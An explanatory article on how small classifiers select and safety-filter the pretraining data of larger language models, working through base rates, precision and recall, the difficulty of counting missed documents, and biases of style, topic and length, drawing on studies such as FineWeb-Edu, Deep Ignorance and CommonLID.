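# Weak classifiers that select the training data of stronger language models

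## Why small classifiers choose what large models read

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers run trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way. For most models, the bulk of this text, called the pretraining corpus, comes from the web.

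Developers get web text from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. The raw text is poor in quality. *MiniCPM4* (MiniCPM Team, 2025), a technical report on a small open model, describes much of it as advertisements, template text, shallow dialogue and repetition, with textbooks and academic writing making up a small fraction.

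A token of boilerplate takes as much compute to train on as a token of a proof, so developers discard a great deal of text. The MiniCPM Team measured the benefit by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, changing only the source of the text. The model trained on FineWeb, an open web corpus with basic cleaning, averaged 42.3 over nine English benchmarks. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had scored as educational, averaged 44.6. Accuracy rose from 59 to 70 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but fell from 34.3 to 31.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

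Nobody can make that selection by hand, so developers use a filter, an automatic rule or model that decides whether a document enters the corpus. The filter is usually a tiny fraction of the size of the model trained on the documents it selects. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers relied on this kind of classifier.

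### Five kinds of filter, from cheap to expensive

The filter that needs the least computation is a word blocklist, which searches a page's text for forbidden words and returns yes or no. It ignores context, so it treats a sex-education page and a pornographic one the same if both contain one of those words. Other simple rules, such as a minimum ratio of letters to other characters, also need very little computation.

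An n-gram perplexity model takes in a page and puts out one number, which measures how surprising the page is by comparison with some reference text, often Wikipedia. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The model counts how often each word follows the n−1 words before it in the reference text, turns the counts into probabilities, and computes for a page of N words

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(word | the n−1 words before it) ).

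A perplexity of 200 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words. Developers discard pages whose perplexity is too high. KenLM is the standard software for this filtering.

With fastText, the developer supplies examples of wanted and unwanted pages, and the program learns to tell them apart. It turns each word and each short run of words into a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors over the page, and passes the average through a single linear layer to get the probability that the page is wanted. The MiniCPM Team's version uses vectors of 256 numbers and runs of up to three tokens. Averaging makes the classifier fast but discards any word order beyond those short runs, so it cannot detect whether the third paragraph follows from the second.

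BERT-sized classifiers keep that information, but only within the text they take as input, which is typically up to 512 tokens. BERT is a language model from 2018, and its common version has roughly 110 million parameters. Models of its type compute a representation of each token that depends on all the other tokens in the input. The classifier then outputs a score for the text.

The most expensive option is a prompted large model, with tens of billions of parameters or more. A developer writes the criterion in plain language, appends the page, and gets a score, with reasons if wanted. This requires no special training, and the developer can change the criterion by editing a paragraph.

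### How one page is scored

The usual method combines the last two kinds. Suppose a retired machinist publishes a 2,000-token web page on grinding a telescope mirror. The page opens with greetings and news of the workshop before it gets to the optics.

The developer first samples pages from the crawl and has a large model score each one. For FineWeb-Edu, the developer prompted Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, to give each page an "educational" score from 0 to 5 by adding points for specific criteria. These scores are the teacher labels. The sample is a tiny fraction of the crawl, so it almost certainly doesn't include the machinist's page.

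Next the developer trains a small model to imitate the large one. In the common set-up, training minimises the average of (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the small model's score for page x and y is the large model's label for that page. The three classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined, FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia, all start from the same base model, which has 110 million parameters and a context window of 512 tokens.

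The small model then scores every page in the crawl, including the machinist's. Unless the pipeline cuts long pages into pieces, only the first quarter of his page fits in the model's window, and that quarter is mostly about the workshop. Suppose the page scores 2.4. The filter keeps only pages that reach a threshold, and the standard thresholds for these classifiers are 3 and 4, so it removes the page. Llama-3-70B, which never processed the page, might well have given the whole of it a 4.

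A threshold of 3 is demanding. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, which had already been through basic cleaning, had a mean score of 1.19 from the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

The developer wants text that makes the finished model better, and the small model's score is three steps removed from that. The prompt uses "educational" as a substitute for that goal, the large model's score stands in for "educational", and the small model's output stands in for the large model's score. Each is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real aim, and each substitution can go wrong separately. For example, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rewards a page's style as well as its content.

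*MiniCPM4* describes an attempt to shorten the chain. The team objects that labels from a large model carry that model's biases, and that hand-picked examples depend on the picker's judgement, which nobody checks until an expensive training run is over. So they tested candidate text by its effect on a model's benchmark scores. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then continued for another 10 billion tokens with the candidate text making up 30 percent of the mix. If the scores rose, they used the candidate text as a source of positive examples for the classifier. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours (GPUs are processors used to train these models), compared with 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

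This scheme still used teacher labels, since its candidates included pages that a large model had scored above 4. The selector, a fastText classifier, was no stronger than before, and the team left its threshold at the default of 0.5 to avoid tuning it. Yet training on the corpus it selected gave an average of 45.9 on the same nine benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora differ in more than one respect, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that well-chosen examples can make up for a weaker classifier, at least in average benchmark scores.

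### What it costs to score a crawl

The same report compares the computing time the two types of classifier need to process 15 trillion tokens. What the team calls an LLM-based classifier takes about 6,000 GPU hours, while fastText takes under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs and no GPU. The second figure amounts to up to 80,000 CPU hours, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, CPUs are cheap and plentiful, and the team also valued the shorter wait between versions of the classifier.

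"LLM-based" is a little misleading here, because the report cites FineWeb for the category, and the classifier run over the crawl was a small model trained to imitate an LLM. A rough calculation supports this. Running a model over text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 110-million-parameter model needs about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations for 15 trillion tokens. Over 6,000 hours, that is around 150 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for one modern GPU.

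If the teacher, Llama-3-70B, scored the crawl instead of the small model, its 70 billion parameters would bring the total to 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 640 times as many, or close to four million GPU hours at the same speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so MiniCPM4's main model, with 8 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens, took roughly 4 × 10²³. Scoring the crawl with Llama-3-70B would therefore have taken about five times as much computation as training the model that the crawl was for.

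A richer developer can afford a larger classifier but still faces the same constraint. Scoring a token takes a third of the compute of training on it, for a model of the same size. If a developer keeps one token in ten, it must score ten tokens for each one it trains on, so a selector as large as the model in training would use more than three times the compute of the training run. Developers also change their classifiers and score the crawl again, which adds to the total. As long as developers run one model over everything and discard most of it, the selector has to be much smaller than the model it selects for, and so weaker at judging the value of a page.

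### Quality, safety and the two kinds of error

Developers use these classifiers to filter training data for quality and for safety. A quality filter keeps the documents it scores as useful for training, while a safety filter removes those it scores as carrying dangerous or unwanted content, such as instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. The two filters can be built the same way. They can also conflict, since a clear set of lecture notes on virology may score high on both.

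Either filter can discard a document it should have kept (wrongful removal) or keep one it should have discarded (wrongful admission). The numbers below describe a hypothetical filter applied to 1,000 pages, 100 of which should be removed.

| | Filter keeps it | Filter removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Should be kept** (900) | Correct admission: 860 | Wrongful removal: 40 |
| **Should be removed** (100) | Wrongful admission: 20 | Correct removal: 80 |

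Two standard measures summarise such a table. Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved a flag, and recall is the share of documents deserving a flag that got one. If this is a safety filter, a flag means removal, and the filter has a precision of 80/120 (67 percent) and a recall of 80/100 (80 percent). Researchers who work on quality filters generally treat good documents as the ones to flag, which gives the same decisions a precision of 860/880 (98 percent) and a recall of 860/900 (96 percent).

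The meaning of "false positive" also reverses. In work on quality filters, it means a bad page that was kept, while in work on safety filters, it means a harmless page that was removed. The terms "wrongful admission" and "wrongful removal" avoid this ambiguity.

A stricter threshold removes more of the unwanted text, whether the filter targets junk or dangerous material, but it also removes more pages that should stay. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Junk mostly wastes computation, whereas a few pages of weapons instructions might matter a good deal, so a developer may reasonably accept many more wrongful removals from a safety filter than from a quality filter. Another measure, the retention rate, is the share of a given group of documents that the filter keeps. In the table it is 88 percent for all pages, 96 percent for the pages that should stay and 20 percent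 for those that should go.

 

These figures depend on knowing which documents should stay, and nobody knows that for a whole crawl. Developers instead estimate the figures on a small set of pages that people or a stronger model have judged, so the estimates are only as good as those judgements.

### What developers disclose

Developers of the strongest current models publish so little about how they select training data that it is hard to tell how closely they follow this recipe. OpenAI's fullest statement is its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the European Union's AI Act. The summary names Common Crawl as a source, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering among the steps before training. It also lists keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint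 with those of known files) and model-based classifiers as possible measures against illegal content.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. Earlier cards gave slightly more detail. The GPT-5 card named safety classifiers and OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful content, while the GPT-5.6 card mentioned only the classifiers. The shorter text is weak evidence of a change in practice, because the European summary from the same week as the Astra card still refers to safety filtering. The missing detail still matters because the Astra card also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data.

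Anthropic's descriptions are about as brief. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reports using several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking as measures against illegal content. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw no meaningful differences between the training section of the November card for Fable 5.2 and those of earlier cards.

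None of these passages gives a classifier's size, what it was trained to predict, its threshold, its precision or recall, or how much text it removed. An outsider can't tell from them whether the selector behind GPT-6 Astra has a hundred million parameters or ten billion. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu classifier for free and run it on any page. Most of what researchers know about these filters' errors therefore comes from open pipelines. Applying it to closed pipelines means assuming that their filters make similar errors, which their developers have given no way to check.

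## What a small error rate means across billions of documents

The safety filter in the previous section's 1,000-page example had a precision of 67 percent. That figure depends as much on the share of pages that deserved removal, which was one in ten, as on the filter. If the same filter ran over a crawl where only one page in 1,000 deserved removal, with the same error rates on each kind of page, its precision would fall below 2 percent.

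### From error rates to counts

Besides its recall, r, two numbers determine what a filter does to a crawl of N documents. The prevalence, p, is the share of documents that deserve a flag. The false-flag rate, f, is the share of all the other documents that the filter flags anyway. The filter therefore flags prN documents rightly and (1 − p)fN wrongly. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

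precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

A hypothetical safety filter with 98 percent recall runs over 10 billion documents, of which 0.1 percent, or 10 million, contain dangerous content. The table gives the results for two false-flag rates.

| | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly removed | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Wrongly removed | 99.9 million | 9.99 million |
| Missed (wrongful admissions) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
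| Precision | about 9% | about 50% |

The filter in the middle column would have a precision of 99 percent on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless documents, but on the crawl it discards ten harmless documents for every dangerous one.

The formula is easier to reason about as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × r / f.

Before the filter runs, the odds that a document is dangerous are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-flag rate (r/f), here 98, which raises them to about 1 to 10. Raising recall from 98 percent to 100 percent would barely change this, while cutting the false-flag rate tenfold would raise the odds tenfold. To reach 90 percent precision, the filter could flag at most about one in 9,000 harmless documents.

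Low precision would do little harm if the errors were random, because the 99.9 million documents wrongly removed are only 1 percent of the harmless ones. But the errors are unlikely to be random. If nearly all of them came from, say, 500 million pages about biology, the filter would remove about a fifth of the biology in the corpus.

At the same error rates, a quality filter has higher precision than a filter for dangerous pages, because useful pages are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose a tenth of the 10 billion documents are worth keeping, and a quality filter admits 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Its precision is 64 percent, but it still discards 200 million good documents and admits 450 million poor ones.

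### An early case: rare languages

Researchers at Google met this problem when they tried to collect web text in a thousand languages. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers to identify the language of a sentence. The version that covered 1,629 languages had a median F1 score of 97.9 percent on held-out test sentences. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

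A 224-language classifier with a median test F1 of 96.8 percent sorted about 100 billion web documents by language. For 17 of the less common languages, people who spoke the language or a close relative of it judged samples of the text the classifier had collected. For the median language, 5.5 percent of the sentences were in the right language.

Caswell and colleagues explain much of the gap with the same formula. They imagine a language with 10,000 pages among 100 billion, and a classifier that has 99 percent recall and wrongly flags one in 10,000 pages in other languages. It finds 9,900 of the right pages and 10 million wrong ones, so only about 0.1 percent of the pages it collects are in the language. This didn't show up in the test because they had balanced their data across languages, whereas the web contains far more English than Oromo.

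The results also varied widely between languages, which a single average for f would not show. Divehi has its own script, and 98.8 percent of the sentences collected for it were in Divehi. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles Portuguese, none were in the right language. Only 5 percent of the Oromo collection was Oromo, and half of its sentences contained the English word "essay" at least three times, because the classifier counted letter sequences and "essa" is very common in Oromo. This kind of error may barely affect accuracy on a test set, but the web has enough English pages about essays to far outnumber the pages written in a small language.

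Discarding sentences with too few known words of the language raised the median precision to 52.5 percent, and a larger classifier, trained partly on the noisy crawl, raised it to 71.2 percent. For Oromo, however, the word list reached 78 percent and the larger classifier only 33 percent. The team advised reporting false-flag rates along with recall, since neither depends on how common the target is. A developer can then combine them with the target's prevalence in the actual crawl to estimate precision.

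### A two-stage safety filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully documented safety filter for pretraining data. The filter was meant to produce language models of 6.9 billion parameters that lacked "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning knowledge of virology and laboratory technique that isn't itself dangerous but can stand in for knowledge that is.

Their filter begins with a blocklist. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects and check that each was relevant to biological risk. Dropping terms that were too common in general biology left 6,178. Many of these are still ordinary vocabulary for a biologist, such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly". A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the corpus.

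In the two-stage version, the remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a newer relative of BERT, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train one of the models.

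The team filtered about 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining and about 89 million for annealing, a short final stage with more scientific and instructional text.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT at a threshold of 0.0105 | not stated | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
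| Blocklist, then ModernBERT at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

A threshold of 0.0105 removes any document that ModernBERT gives more than about a 1 percent chance of containing target content. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, and models trained on the filtered text scored much lower on questions about the target biology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite this filter as a warning about precision, writing in *Beyond Data Filtering* that its "hazardous biology classifier" has a precision of only 44 percent at a recall of 98 percent. But the appendix to *Deep Ignorance* gives those figures for the blocklist alone. It gives no precision or recall for ModernBERT, so the error rates of the full two-stage filter are unknown.

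Even the blocklist's 44 percent precision applies only to the test set, not to the crawl. Of the 30,330 documents in the test set, 36 percent belonged to the target category, a far higher share than on the web. Most of the test documents were scientific papers or machine-written variants of them. The other 7,664 were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had then labelled.

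That choice largely determines the result. Without the web pages, the blocklist had a precision of 58.28 percent and a recall of 98.02 percent. Llama had judged 1,027 of the added pages on target and 6,637 off target. Counting all of them as flagged, as they must have been, gives a precision of 44.02 percent and a recall of 98.21 percent, exactly the published figures. So the 98 percent recall measures how well the blocklist catches papers from the same collection that supplied its terms. The test could not have included a dangerous web page that the blocklist had missed.

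Llama's labels allow a better estimate of precision. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages and classified 8,538 of them, or 11 percent, as correctly flagged. If those pages were typical and Llama's labels are right, the blocklist wrongly removed about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents it excluded from pretraining.

The same figures imply that about 1 percent of the crawl was target content, if the blocklist missed little, and that the false-flag rate was about 7.5 percent. On the test set, which contained many biology papers and pages already flagged, the false-flag rate was 69 percent. Despite the lower false-flag rate on the crawl, the blocklist's precision there was only a quarter as high as on the test set, because so few of the crawled documents were on target.

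At a threshold of 0.5, ModernBERT removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, close to the 0.96 percent that Llama's labels would imply. This suggests ModernBERT learned to reproduce those labels fairly well, but the close match can't show whether the labels were right. Documents that the blocklist passes also never reach ModernBERT.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

A developer who knows p, r and f can use the formula to correct for prevalence. Correcting for changes in r and f is harder, and both can change a lot when a classifier is run on web pages instead of test documents.

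Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label lines of web text in 109 languages and language varieties, then tested eight widely used language identification classifiers. GlotLID, one of the strongest, averaged an F1 of 96.5 percent on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 percent on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. All eight classifiers did worse on the web text, though the two sets contain different languages, so the type of text may not account for the whole drop. For many rare languages, most of the available training text is religious, and a classifier trained on the Bible may do poorly on a forum post.

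Safety filters have a further difficulty, which is that labelled examples of dangerous web pages are scarce. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic, had none to begin with. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried what they count as six classification methods, of five main types:

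- a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of what counts as harmful;
- a comparison of two language models, one of them specialised in weapons material, which flags a document that the specialised model predicts much better than the other does;
- a fastText classifier using single words and pairs of words;
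- a search for names on a list of hazardous items, scored by how densely they occur.

The team tested the classifiers on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. The team didn't score the name search this way because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

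Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team used the small model and tried adding either the name search or the prompted classifier to it. They trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each, and measured accuracy on the hazard questions in WMDP. Adding the name search brought no consistent benefit. The small model's filter worked on its own, but adding the prompted classifier as a second step made it worse, even though that classifier had the best test score. The resulting language models did slightly better on the hazard questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

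Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is plausible because every test document was a Claude model's answer to an exam question, whereas a web page may contain two hazardous paragraphs within a long discussion of something else. They also suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

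The team therefore used only the small model. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on the hazard questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing would give 25 percent, so filtering cut the advantage over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

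This is evidence that the filter worked, because it comes from trained models rather than another classifier test, but the effect is modest for a classifier with an F1 of 0.94. The filter may have missed more on the crawl than on the test. The model might also have been able to answer some hazard questions from harmless science, in which case even a perfect filter would leave part of the advantage in place. The team checked samples of flagged documents and found that they did contain the intended material. That is reassuring about the filter's precision but not its recall, because the samples exclude any documents the filter missed.

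An F1 score also doesn't determine the false-flag rate, f. If precision and recall were both 94 percent on an evenly balanced test set, f would be 6 percent, and at a prevalence of 0.1 percent the filter's precision on a crawl would be about 1.5 percent. The study doesn't report the balance of its test set or the share of the corpus it removed, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real filter.

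Testing on documents from the corpus itself reduces the mismatch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and tested its document classifier on FineWeb-Edu pages. The classifier had an F1 of 0.941 against labels from Claude Sonnet 4, so the score measures agreement with that model. The paper also found that, given enough pretraining compute, a poor classifier can still filter effectively if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts more wrongful removals. How far to lower the threshold depends on how much the filter is missing.

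### Counting what the filter missed

Wrongful removals are easy to estimate from a random sample. In the worked example with f = 1 percent, the filter removes about 110 million documents, and 91 percent of them are harmless. Reading 400 of the removed documents gives an estimate of precision to within about three percentage points. Caswell and colleagues measured precision this way, mostly with 100 sentences per language, but they measured recall on the clean test set rather than on the crawl.

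Misses are far harder to count because they are scattered through everything the filter kept. In the example, the 200,000 missed documents are among 9.89 billion kept documents, or about one in 50,000. A random sample of 100,000 kept documents would contain about two misses on average, and one person reading a document a minute would need more than 40 working weeks to get through it. About one sample in eight would contain no misses. A reader who found two could conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the filter had missed between 24,000 and 710,000 documents.

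Reducing a filter's misses may be worthwhile, since even a small share of them can undo much of its effect. Shilov and colleagues filtered the Spanish stories out of a collection of English and Spanish children's stories, then trained a small model on what remained. The model's predictions of Spanish text improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

A sample with no misses still gives an upper limit. If a share q of the kept documents are misses, the chance that n random documents include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for q gives approximately

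q = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n documents with no misses, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The next table applies it to the worked example, taking the 9.8 million correct removals as known.

| Kept documents read, with no misses found | Misses could be as many as | Recall could be as low as | Misses such a sample would contain on average |
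|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.7 million | 25% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 million | 77% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 297,000 | 97% | 2 |

A filter could miss three-quarters of the dangerous material even if a team reads 1,000 of the documents it kept and finds nothing wrong.

A large model can read the sample instead, but the base-rate problem applies to it too. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, then among 100,000 kept documents it would flag about 100 harmless ones along with the two real misses. People can check about that many in a day, which is far less work than reading the whole sample. But they would not see any miss that the model failed to flag.

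Stratified sampling makes better use of the reading time. The developer divides the kept documents into bands by classifier score and reads many more from the bands just below the removal threshold, where misses should be most common. If band k contains Nₖ documents, and a reader finds mₖ misses among the nₖ documents sampled from it, the estimated total is

Σ Nₖ × mₖ / nₖ.

Multiplying by the size of each band corrects for the heavier sampling near the threshold.

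Suppose 180,000 of the 200,000 misses are among the 20 million kept documents with the highest scores. A sample of 5,000 from that band would contain about 45 misses, enough to estimate the band's total to within about 30 percent. The other 20,000 misses are among the 9.87 billion documents with lower scores. If the developer used the remaining 95,000 readings there, the sample would probably contain no misses, and the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 310,000. Stratified sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the misses near the cutoff, but leaves almost as much doubt as before about dangerous documents that the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

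To find those, a developer needs a search method that doesn't depend on the same classifier, such as a keyword search or a classifier trained on different data. The second method helps only if it fails on different documents from the first. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues faced the same limit when they collected web text for their language test. Random sampling was impractical for rare languages, so they used three existing classifiers to propose documents and added documents from a corpus built with a fourth. Text that none of the four recognised had almost no chance of selection, and some volunteers found very few documents to label in their own languages.

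## Errors that follow style, subject and language

Wrongful removals do more harm when they are concentrated in one subject, as in the earlier biology example, than when they are random. The developer can make up for random losses by crawling more pages, but if nearly all the errors are on football pages, the filter will discard the new football pages too. Such errors are systematic, meaning that the chance of an error depends on a page's subject, author or style.

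### How selection changes the mixture

Let p(x) be the chance of drawing document x at random from the crawl, and k(x) the chance that the filter keeps it. The chance of drawing x from the filtered corpus is then

q(x) = p(x) k(x) / K, where K = Σ p(x) k(x).

Filtering multiplies each document's share of the corpus by k(x)/K, where K is the overall retention rate, the average of k over the crawl. If k(x) is the same for every document, this factor is 1, so the corpus shrinks but its composition doesn't change.

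A filter with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision about the same page, so k(x) is either 0 or 1 for each page. The formula is more informative for groups of pages. Suppose a subject makes up 1 percent of the crawl, and the filter keeps 2 percent of its pages and 10 percent of all others. Then K = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.0992, and the subject's new share is 0.0002/0.0992, or about 0.2 percent, a fifth of its original share. The overall retention rate is 9.92 percent instead of 10, so a developer who watched only that rate would notice almost nothing.

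A filter makes a systematic error on a subject if it removes good pages on that subject more often than equally good pages on other subjects. A low retention rate for the subject doesn't prove such an error, because a good filter should remove most of the pages if most of them are junk.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two filters changed the mix of topics and formats in a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. They sorted the corpus into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, then kept the 29 billion tokens that each filter scored highest. One filter was the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and the other was from DCLM, an open project on selecting training data. The DCLM filter is a fastText classifier trained to recognise text resembling a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives each group's share of the text, in percent.

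| Topic or format | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

Both filters kept about 14.5 percent of the tokens, so the formula also gives a retention rate for each group. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 3 percent of the text on games, and DCLM's kept about 23 percent. If both classifiers measured the same quality accurately, those rates would be close. For any one purpose, at most one of the classifiers can be a good guide to how much text on games to keep.

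### What the positive examples have in common

DCLM's method doesn't need a large model to score pages. Its classifier learns from positive examples, with a sample of ordinary web pages as the negatives. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier would output

s(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + p(x)),

where h(x) is how common document x is among the positives and p(x) is how common it is on the web, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *The data-quality illusion*. The score therefore rises with any feature that is more common in the positives, whether or not the developer chose them for it.

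The team, from Apple, found that one such feature was length. They trained one classifier on positive examples from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and negative examples from a large web corpus. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. Its only input was an embedding of each page, a list of 384 numbers that a small language model computes from the text, so the embedding evidently carried enough information about length.

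Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca texts didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when the team chose shorter web pages as negatives, so that length no longer helped separate the two sets. A classifier trained with positives from KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific papers and blogs, didn't show the bias. Matching the lengths doesn't remove other differences between the sets, such as the tone of a chatbot's answer, and developers can match only the features they think to measure.

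### What the teacher labels reward

The prompt used to produce the teacher labels can itself favour a subject or style. Under the FineWeb-Edu prompt, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint, the teacher model scores how useful a page would be for teaching at primary and grade-school level. A page can earn the third point even if its concepts are too complex for those pupils. To earn the fourth, its concepts must not be too advanced, and its writing must be clear and consistent. A model that followed these instructions exactly would give a graduate text on topology at most 3 points, so a threshold of 4 would exclude the text. Some of the preference for simple, tidy prose therefore comes from the developer's instructions.

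A large model can also add its own preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges of paired answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five strongly favoured markdown, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, and four of the models chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The effect on teacher labels could be smaller, because the models judged answers to prompts rather than web pages, but one of the four was a Llama model, from the same family as FineWeb-Edu's teacher.

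### What a small model cannot tell apart

Even perfect labels wouldn't prevent systematic errors in the small model. Training minimises squared error, so the model's best score for pages it can't tell apart is their average label.

Suppose the teacher gave one in ten chatty first-person pages a 4 and the rest a 1, but a small model can't tell which are which. It gives them all the average score, 1.3, so a filter with a threshold of 3 removes the good pages with the others. Suppose the teacher also gave 70 percent of pages in a textbook tone a 4 and the rest a 1, and the model can't tell these apart either. It scores them all at 3.1, so the filter keeps them all. The filter then wrongly removes only chatty pages and wrongly keeps only textbook-style ones, even though the teacher's labels were right.

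Real classifiers make finer distinctions than this, but a short reading window limits them. The first 512 tokens of a page usually show its style and general subject but often little of its substance, as with the retired machinist's page on telescope mirrors.

Imitation errors are also more common on some types of page than others. Wettig and colleagues labeled pages by topic and format using 140-million-parameter models trained to imitate Llama 3.1 405B. On pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, the small models chose the same topic 93.5 percent of the time and the same format 91.8 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 87.1 percent for the worst topic and 80.5 percent for the worst format. These models classify pages by topic and format, not quality, but quality classifiers of similar size also have to imitate a large model.

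Pages from the same website also tend to get similar scores. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran ten classifiers on three million pages from about 530,000 sites and found that 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores was between sites rather than within them. Some of this must reflect real differences in quality. But if a classifier scores a site's style too low, it will probably score most of the site's pages too low, and the filter may remove nearly all of them.

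### The same facts in Wikipedia style

To test the effect of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B, a large model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two from Nvidia's NemoCurator software then scored both versions.

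| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Admitted at a threshold of 3 after an original score of 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu's figure as about 7 percent instead of 6. That classifier had the smallest average shift, but it did worst at the stricter threshold of 4, where it wrongly admitted about 1 percent of the rewritten documents.

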